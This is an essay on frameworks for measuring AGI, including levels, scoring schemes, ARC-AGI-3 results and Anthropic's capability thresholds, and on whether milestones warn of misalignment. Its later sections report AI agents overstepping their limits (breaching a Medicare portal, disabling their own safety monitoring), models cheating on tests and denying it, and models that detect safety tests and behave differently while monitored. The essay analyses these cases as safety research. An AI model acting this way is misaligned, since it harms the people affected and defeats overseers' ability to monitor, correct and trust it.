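|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs for a program |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
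| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

Above the Emerging level, the percentiles rank a system only against adults who have the relevant skill, so its English essays are compared with those of fluent, literate people. A general system must reach a level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, to be rated at that level. In 2023, ChatGPT could write short essays at the Competent level, but its weaker mathematics and factual accuracy kept its overall rating at Emerging.

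Rival definitions of AGI also fit at different levels. Morris and colleagues place Blaise Agüera y Arcas's view, that the early language models were already AGI, at Emerging. They put Shane Legg's definition, a machine that can do the mental tasks people typically can, at Competent, and the definition in OpenAI's charter at Virtuoso. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore agree about what a machine can do and differ only over which level should be called AGI.

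"Levels of AGI" doesn't include a test. It suggests that a system would have to pass a very high share of the tasks at a given level, though probably not all, and leaves both the share and the tasks to later research. People therefore disagree about whether the best models of late 2026 count as Competent AGI. On GDPval, these models appear to match skilled adults at much desk work, but they fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

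This scheme classes a system's generality as either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, criticised this two-way split and proposed five degrees of generality, which depend on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. This seems an improvement, because a system that could do all office work and nothing else would not fit well into either of the original categories.

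A separate scale covers autonomy, meaning how much people leave to the machine. It runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes higher autonomy practical, but people still choose how much to allow, and a hospital could use an Expert-level AI only as a consultant. Morris and colleagues thought full autonomy would probably become practical only with Virtuoso AGI. Companies have already given less capable systems a lot of autonomy. Andon Labs, for example, let an AI agent called Luna hire staff and run a shop, though few people would call its underlying model even an Expert.

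### Stages used by companies

OpenAI has its own scale. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its employees five stages:

1. chatbots, which can hold a conversation
2. reasoners, which can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools
3. agents, which can spend several days acting on a user's behalf
4. innovators, which can help with invention
5. organizations, which can do the work of a whole organisation

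At the time, OpenAI placed itself at the first stage and close to the second. AI has since reached the first four, at least on an ordinary reading of them, while the fifth remains open. Carlini's agents spent two weeks writing a compiler, and OpenAI's models have proved new theorems.

The stages are easy to remember, but they mix ability with autonomy, which the DeepMind scheme keeps separate. So a system can attempt a late stage while it is still weak at an early one. For example, Luna already does the work of a small organisation, though it does this work badly.

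Labels from different scales are also easy to confuse. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the business consultancy Forrester, rates GPT-6 Astra as "competent" AGI on a four-stage scale. Forrester defines "competent" as working effectively in one domain under close supervision, a much lower standard than matching the median skilled adult at most mental tasks.

### *A Definition of AGI*

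In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, including Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, published *A Definition of AGI*, the most detailed attempt so far to quantify AGI. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and gives that level a score of 100 per cent.

The scoring is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, which guides the design of most major intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory through factor analysis, in which they give many people many tests and look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at recalling word lists are usually good at recalling stories too, the two tests probably draw on a common ability. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad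 abilities below it and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the definition with a list of 16 broad abilities by Kevin McGrew, a psychologist and one of the definition's 33 authors. The definition leaves out six physical or sensory abilities and forms ten areas from the rest, each worth 10 points.

| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
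|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the hidden rule for sorting some cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a story the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
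| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly choose the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each area's points are divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, deduction is worth 2 points, induction 4, understanding other people's beliefs 2, planning 1 and adaptation 1. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, beliefs and planning, half marks for induction and nothing for adaptation, for a total of 7 out of 10. The adaptation task comes from a clinical test in which people sort cards by an unstated rule and learn only whether each choice was right.

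The definition specifies tasks and gives examples, but it isn't a fixed set of questions. Graders may use the best tests available and should rephrase questions in case a company has trained its model on them. This makes the definition harder to game and slower to become obsolete, but two careful graders could give the same model different scores.

GPT-5's most striking result is its zero for long-term memory storage. The tasks require a system to remember new information, such as a shopping list, a colleague's name or a new way of formatting a balance sheet, after a conversation ends. Developers often compensate by giving a model a very long text to read each time. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that they become too costly and unwieldy for jobs that build on weeks of experience.

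No 2026 model appears to have a published score. The project's website still gives only the totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, uses the original figures. Astra would probably earn most of the reasoning points that GPT-5 missed, given its success at unfamiliar puzzle games. Its memory score is harder to predict, because graders would have to decide whether an agent's written notes count as stored memories. No system has been shown to meet the definition by scoring 100 per cent.

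### How the average changes the score

GPT-5's total of 57 per cent is an arithmetic mean, so a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten area scores and takes the tenth root, gives a lower total when the scores are uneven. The minimum counts only the weakest area. The table shows all three for GPT-5 and some invented variations, with each area expressed as a percentage.

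| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as published | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 with vision raised from 40 to 70 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 with memory storage raised from 0 to 10 | 58 | 49 | 10 |
| GPT-5 with memory storage raised from 0 to 30 | 60 | 54 | 30 |
| 57 in every area | 57 | 57 | 57 |

The same model is more than halfway to AGI by the arithmetic mean but scores zero by the other two methods. Better vision and better memory would each add three points to the arithmetic mean, but only better memory would lift the other two scores above zero. The geometric mean then exaggerates the improvement, jumping from 0 to 49 when the score for one ability rises from 0 to 10%.

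Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise that uses a whole family of averages. For ten area scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, each average has the form

((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) ÷ 10)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, weak areas count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, gives the stricter harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the lowest area's score as *p* falls further. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, giving scores of 7 per cent for GPT-4 and 24 per cent for GPT-5. His arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58 per cent, one point above the score in the current version of *A Definition of AGI*.

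Fourati is right that a high average can hide a disabling weakness, but his figures depend on a technical choice. He reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5, although a geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero. He got 16 by replacing the zero with a millionth of a full score. Using a hundredth would have given about 39. He also points out that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark on which two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18. This is weak support, because a benchmark score depends on how hard the designers made the questions.

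An average can also be misleading within a single area. GPT-5 scored 6 points for auditory processing, with 4 for recognising speech, 2 for its voice, and none for rhythm, musical judgement or distinguishing speech sounds. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes scoring each family of abilities by the worst result on any of its sets of tests, which would reduce GPT-5's auditory score to zero.

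*A Definition of AGI* warns that the total score could mislead. A system that scored 90 per cent overall but could not store long-term memories would still have a kind of amnesia, so the paper recommends publishing the whole profile beside the total.

The choice of tests can change which model ranks first. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) compares two composite rankings from September, one by Epoch AI and one by Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI combined more than 50 benchmarks and put Astra clearly in the lead. Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 points, the same as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66.

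### DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 Google DeepMind proposed comparing AI with a measured sample of people, ability by ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten mental faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of them.

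The procedure has three steps. Evaluators give the system a range of tasks for each faculty, preferably unpublished and checked by outsiders. They then give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms in each faculty. A result of 70 then means the same for memory as for reasoning, which isn't true of points for completed tasks.

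The researchers think a system below the human median in even one faculty would clearly lack the generality of human intelligence. Kahn describes the median in all ten faculties as their minimum for AGI. The researchers say only that a system that reached that median in all ten would probably do well in many real situations. Even a system in the 99th percentile on everything would need further scrutiny, because no sample captures the full range of human ability.

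The median is a demanding standard because few people are above it in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be. Human abilities tend to go together, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the share would be about one in 11 under the usual bell-curve assumptions. A machine could therefore fail this test while having a better profile than most people in the sample.

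Nobody can yet apply the framework in full because many of the tests don't exist, so whether any system meets the median standard remains open. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and their three example profiles are hypothetical. Google DeepMind announced a contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, with $200,000 in prizes for tests of those four faculties and executive functions, the five areas where existing tests were weakest. Good tests of these faculties would be useful even to people who reject the framework, since a benchmark of attention doesn't depend on any definition of AGI.

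DeepMind's approach also differs from *A Definition of AGI* in how it treats workarounds. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and they care whether it remembers something, not how. An agent that reliably consults its own notes could therefore do well in memory. They acknowledge that a model then seems to become more intelligent when given better software, much as a person might with a calculator. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer measures what it remembers. Their partial remedy is to give the people in the comparison the same tools.

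### Learning efficiency and GPT-6 Astra

François Chollet, the computer scientist who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. He therefore thinks tests of existing skill measure the wrong thing. Suppose two people play chess equally well, one after 50 games and the other after 50,000. A test of skill would rate them the same, but Chollet would consider the first more intelligent. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, accordingly requires an AGI to match people in both the range of skills it can learn and how efficiently it learns them.

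In ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Scores rose quickly in 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. According to Pixel Magazine, GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent, before Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September. Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he expected and moved his AGI forecast earlier.

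Astra's 99.9 per cent on the same games came with the adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests, an alternative to the standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test). With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much this matters at different settings for how long the model thinks:

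| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Alternative harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The test cost less when Astra thought more, because Astra then needed fewer actions to solve each game. When its earlier reasoning was preserved, the effort setting hardly affected the score.

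OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure in its first paragraph. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the result to the harness. That is only partly fair, because the harness explains the gap between Astra's two scores but not why Astra did twice as well as Opus 5 under the standard conditions. The standard harness suits comparisons between companies' models because it treats them all alike, while the alternative suits comparisons with human players, who also remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

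Neither score satisfies Chollet's definition, which is still unmet. The definition covers any skill a person can learn, while ARC-AGI-3 covers one kind of game. It also includes efficiency, and Astra played efficiently after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Forrester adds that Astra loses what it learns in a game when the run ends, the same weakness that gave GPT-5 a zero for memory storage. ARC Prize says its benchmarks measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI and must advance as AI does, so a perfect score on one edition means a new one is needed.

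### Theory, weights and thresholds

CHC theory describes how abilities vary among people, and the same groupings may not hold for machines. Someone who can repeat a long string of digits usually has a good working memory, but a program can repeat a million digits without being able to follow a conversation. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that tests designed for people might not measure the same abilities in computers. The two lists of ten support this concern, because they differ even though both teams started from research on the human mind. *A Definition of AGI* has separate areas for mathematics and speed, while DeepMind's list has neither but includes attention and social cognition.

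The best reply is that a borrowed structure is still harder to manipulate than one invented to grade AI. Aguilera Briones points out that the ten areas come from earlier psychological theory, so a company can't quietly drop the ones where its model does badly. Testing many narrow abilities also reduces the risk that one misleading result decides the score. Burnell and colleagues call their own list a starting point and expect AI to develop abilities that don't fit it.

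The equal weights are easier to criticise. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that scores 90 per cent for speed and nothing for memory storage should get 9 points towards general intelligence. He also objects that the method tests a system only once. *A Definition of AGI* concedes that its weights are one of many reasonable choices. Doubling the weight of any single area would leave GPT-5's score, which is 57 per cent with equal weights, between 52 and 61. Treating memory storage and retrieval as one area, as McGrew's list does, would raise it to 61. Both changes are small compared with the drop to 0 that comes from using a geometric mean.

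A score also has no natural point at which anyone should act. A law that applied from 80 per cent, for example, would bring back the single threshold that grading was meant to replace, and companies would have an incentive to stay just below it. Morris and colleagues partly address this by linking their levels to particular risks. They expect widespread job losses at the Expert level and the most extreme dangers at Virtuoso and above.

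Even so, they recognise that a general level can be too coarse a guide. Their example is a system that becomes expert in chemical engineering before it is any good at ethical reasoning, which might still rank low overall. *A Definition of AGI* likewise notes that an AI able to design a pandemic pathogen or attack a country's power grid could arrive before AGI. A regulator worried about either ability would learn more from testing for it directly than from any average.

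## Whether capability milestones warn of dangerous misalignment

A positive result on a direct test for a dangerous ability shows that an AI system could do harm, but not that it will, so a regulator still has to interpret it. Many safety researchers worry most about misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its makers did not intend. A capability milestone can help with that worry only if reaching it warns of dangerous misalignment.

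### What makes a warning sign useful

The value of a warning sign depends on three quantities:

- its hit rate, the chance that it appears before the danger if the danger is coming
- its false-alarm rate, the chance that it appears although no danger is coming
- its lead time

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate determine how far the sign should change anyone's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at 10 per cent. They are watching for an early sign with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a catastrophe once the sign has appeared is

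(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26

or about 31 per cent. If the sign never appears, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. A second sign, with a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, would raise the chance to 91 per cent.

The second sign is much better evidence, but suppose it appears only as the catastrophe begins, while the early sign appears four years earlier. Suppose also that preparing takes two years, costs 5 units and prevents a loss of 100 units.

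| What officials do | Expected loss prevented | Expected cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare if the early sign appears | 8 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Prepare if the late sign appears | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Prepare now | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Acting on the late sign is worse than ignoring it, because officials pay for preparations that they cannot finish. Waiting for the early sign is the best policy here only because preparing is expensive. If preparing cost 2 units instead of 5, doing it now would be better, with a net benefit of 8 against about 7.5 for waiting. Etzioni promised "ample time" without making such a calculation.

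### Agreeing on signs beforehand

One argument for milestones is that people who name them in advance find it harder to explain them away later. Wood (2023), in *Agreement on AGI canary signals?*, hoped that naming them would end the stand-off between people who see AI as a grave threat and people who think the risks are exaggerated. Someone who names a milestone accepts that they will have to rethink their view if AI reaches it, even if they don't expect that to happen.

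The futurist David Wood ran a survey asking which signs people could agree on beforehand as showing that an AI was "about to move catastrophically beyond the control of humans" and that drastic action was urgent. Most of the answers he published describe an AI's behavior, such as refusing commands, acting in secret, seeking power or asking for control of systems that modern life depends on. One respondent, who had once thought the Turing test a good warning sign but no longer did, wanted a list of signs but did not expect people to agree on one. The day after Wood posted the answers, a reader commented that almost everything in them had already happened.

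The survey collected suggested warning signs but did not specify who would judge whether a sign had appeared or what the agreed response would be. Wood recognized that evidence has to work in both directions, and he considered asking in the next round which signs should make people *less* worried. Anyone who would raise their estimate of the risk when a warning sign appears should lower it, at least slightly, for as long as the sign does not appear.

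A better argument for milestones is that dangerous acts require certain abilities. An AI that cannot write working code cannot break into a bank's computers, whatever its aims. Failing a capability test is therefore good evidence of safety, provided the system was trying to pass. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, accordingly allows a developer's first argument that its AI will not commit sabotage to rest heavily on what the AI cannot do. Once the AI can do those things, the developer needs a different argument. A milestone can thus show when a particular argument for safety no longer holds, even if it provides no evidence about whether the danger is real.

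### "There's No Fire Alarm"

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that no sign of AGI would get people to act together. He began with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student had independently had a 75 per cent chance of responding, at least one would have responded in about 98 per cent of groups.

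Yudkowsky attributes this to people in a group checking whether anyone else is worried while trying to appear calm themselves. A ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, but people leave when they hear one because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected many signs of AGI, all of them open to dispute, but none that would work like a fire alarm.

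Yudkowsky thought early signs of AGI would be hard to read even for experts. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. People outside the leading team know even less. Yudkowsky also pointed out that the first impressive tasks machines master tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. When Deep Blue won at chess, people mainly learned that chess was easier for a machine than they had thought.

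At one conference, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked a panel of famous researchers, most of whom had just agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing that AI certainly could not do within two years. After a silence, two panelists tentatively named emptying a dishwasher without breaking the dishes and scoring 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas. Researchers who cannot say what AI will be unable to do in two years have little basis for confident predictions about the next twenty.

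One reader of the essay used a 20-sided die to explain the problem. If someone keeps rolling until a 1 comes up, the expected number of rolls remaining is 20 before every roll, including the last. If the remaining breakthroughs arrive in this way, the expected wait for AGI will not shrink as AGI approaches. A milestone gives useful advance warning only if it is evidence of how many breakthroughs are left.

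Yudkowsky was largely right that capability milestones would not convince most people that AGI was imminent. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, a short explainer, notes that AI has achieved goals once proposed as alarms, including chess, Go and the Turing test, without having that effect. Its example of a possible future alarm is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. When AI reached that standard in 2025, one response was that five of the problems happened to be fairly easy.

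His prediction about the silence is harder to judge. He wrote that, at any time before the end, people would not be able to treat AGI as imminent without fear of looking foolish. By late 2026 the heads of AI companies were publicly treating it as imminent, and Croxton reported experts' forecasts of superintelligence within about a year as ordinary news. He allowed that the signs might become blatant shortly before the end, so this counts against his argument unless the end is close.

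### Ability and aims

Yudkowsky's essay is about how near AGI is. Misalignment adds a separate problem, because a system's abilities are very weak evidence of what it will use them for. Suppose well-behaved and badly behaved systems are equally likely to learn how to find flaws in software. Discovering that a system can find them then doesn't change the probability that it is badly behaved, though the ability does increase the harm it could do if it behaved badly.

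How much warning a milestone would give is also uncertain. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A milestone halfway to a dangerous ability gives little warning if the very next model has that ability.

An AI system's conduct is more direct evidence of its aims than a capability milestone is. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own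 monitoring* (October 2026), reports that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

An agent that oversteps its instructions may have an aim of its own, or it may be pursuing its assigned task too aggressively. Either can cause serious damage, but people who fear misaligned AI usually have the first in mind. Even OpenAI could not tell which of the two it was seeing.

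Some bad conduct is also too common to help identify the most dangerous models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its counts as a minimum because its monitor may have missed some attempts. In the most extreme case, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model's persistent attempts to cheat set off a security alert but did no damage. These results are good evidence that current training does not produce honest systems.

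### Models that suspect a test

Good conduct is weak evidence if a system behaves well only because it thinks someone is checking. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has noticed the same problem, and that a model that recognises a test may give the answers evaluators expect.

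Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is harmless if the model suspected it was being tested. Suspecting a test is not misconduct, and a harmless model will behave just as well if it does, but a dangerous model may pass because it recognises the test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one model in ten has dangerous aims and that harmless models always pass. A dangerous model fails 80 per cent of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, but only 20 per cent of the time if it does. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent if the model did not recognise the test, but only to about 8 per cent if it did.

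The two kinds of sign therefore fail in different ways:

| | Signs of capability | Signs of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| What they reveal | How much harm a system could do | What a system tends to do |
| Usual false alarm | Harmless systems have the ability too | An accident or a badly designed task |
| Usual miss | The ability arrives suddenly, or the system hides it | The system behaves well because it suspects a test |
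| Lead time | Possibly years | Possibly none, if the first serious act is the catastrophe |

Models' behaviour also becomes harder to monitor as they become more capable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that allow a monitor to catch an agent doing something undesirable. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. For example, models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. Capability milestones can therefore also help people judge how far to trust a model's record of good behaviour.

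### Thresholds with duties attached

Some AI companies have published their own warning signs, called capability thresholds. A company names an ability in advance and says what it will do once its models have it. Unlike Wood's list, these thresholds come with a planned response and someone to judge whether they have been reached, although the judge is usually the company itself.

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for automated AI research. Under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic can meet it in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires all of the following:

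- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain, because the gains from two normal years multiply.

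This definition is precise, but measuring it has proved difficult. Anthropic (2026) clarified the wording in April after readers found it unclear. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found that the company's models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests. Anthropic's judgement therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

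On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its stock market listing that the threshold had been met. Its reasons were its expectations for future models and the speed of its progress as a whole, not the observed performance of the models it already had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. In the 26 October version, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened to it once. The third version, which contained the declaration, came one day after Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

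Relying on expectations is sensible because the research behind faster progress is already done by the time that progress appears in benchmark scores. Anthropic accepted a greater risk of a false alarm in exchange for more lead time. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

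The alarm may still have been late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The threshold of 2 lies inside that range, so even people with access to the company's private data can dispute whether the models have crossed it, as with the smoke in Yudkowsky's analogy.

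Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Her *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains why this canary may give little warning. She argues that better algorithms are only one source of progress, and that researchers' labour is only one of the things needed to find them. To double overall progress, AI would therefore have to speed up the researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold. If faster research produces better models, which speed up research again, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The tenfold figure rests on a very simple model, and Cotra calls it very uncertain. But even if her timeline is wrong by several years, governments could have less time than they need to prepare.

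### What followed Anthropic's declaration

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It once pledged to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, but dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments.

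The remaining duties are mostly monitoring and reporting. Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, assess alignment regularly, and keep records of all critical AI development, which AI will search for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. It will also publish risk reports and submit them to outside review. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including a strong argument that no model has acquired dangerous goals, but says it cannot promise to follow those recommendations on its own. It promises more firmly that if it has a model that crosses the threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until there is a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

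The policy's strictest requirement for outside review applies to reports on models that have crossed the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met without identifying any such model, so it is unclear when the requirement takes effect.

Two days after the filing, Zinner could find no separate announcement of the declaration. Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. By early December it had not announced a pause or slowdown of its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the original filing that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did, and that its core business plan was to use AI to improve AI. Anthropic therefore has a reason to treat the warning as less serious, because it is trying to bring about the danger it is watching for.

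### Whether any sign changed what people did

No government or laboratory appears to have changed course because AI passed a milestone on the public lists, which range from conversation with Alexa to gold at the Olympiad, though a few other signs did have consequences.

| Sign | Kind | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave serious help with making biological or chemical weapons (May 2025) | Capability, with duties attached | Anthropic added security measures and filters, which its 2026 policy keeps in force |
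| Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met (November 2026) | Capability, with duties attached | Anthropic promised further reports and announced no pause |
| AI agents acted against real people during a UK government test (disclosed August 2026) | Conduct | AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests |
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal (June 2026) | Conduct | The Australian government began planning tighter rules |

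The weapons threshold is the best evidence that a capability milestone can work. Anthropic had decided its response in advance, the measures were affordable, and it acted before it was sure the model had reached the threshold. The research threshold is also precisely defined, but slowing down, the most important response, would cost the company far more.

AISI's pause shows how quickly an organisation can react to how models behave. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. It was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October. But the agents had already acted against real people, so their behaviour gave no warning of that harm. The pause also covered only the institute's own tests, and the companies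 whose models it examines went on building more capable ones.
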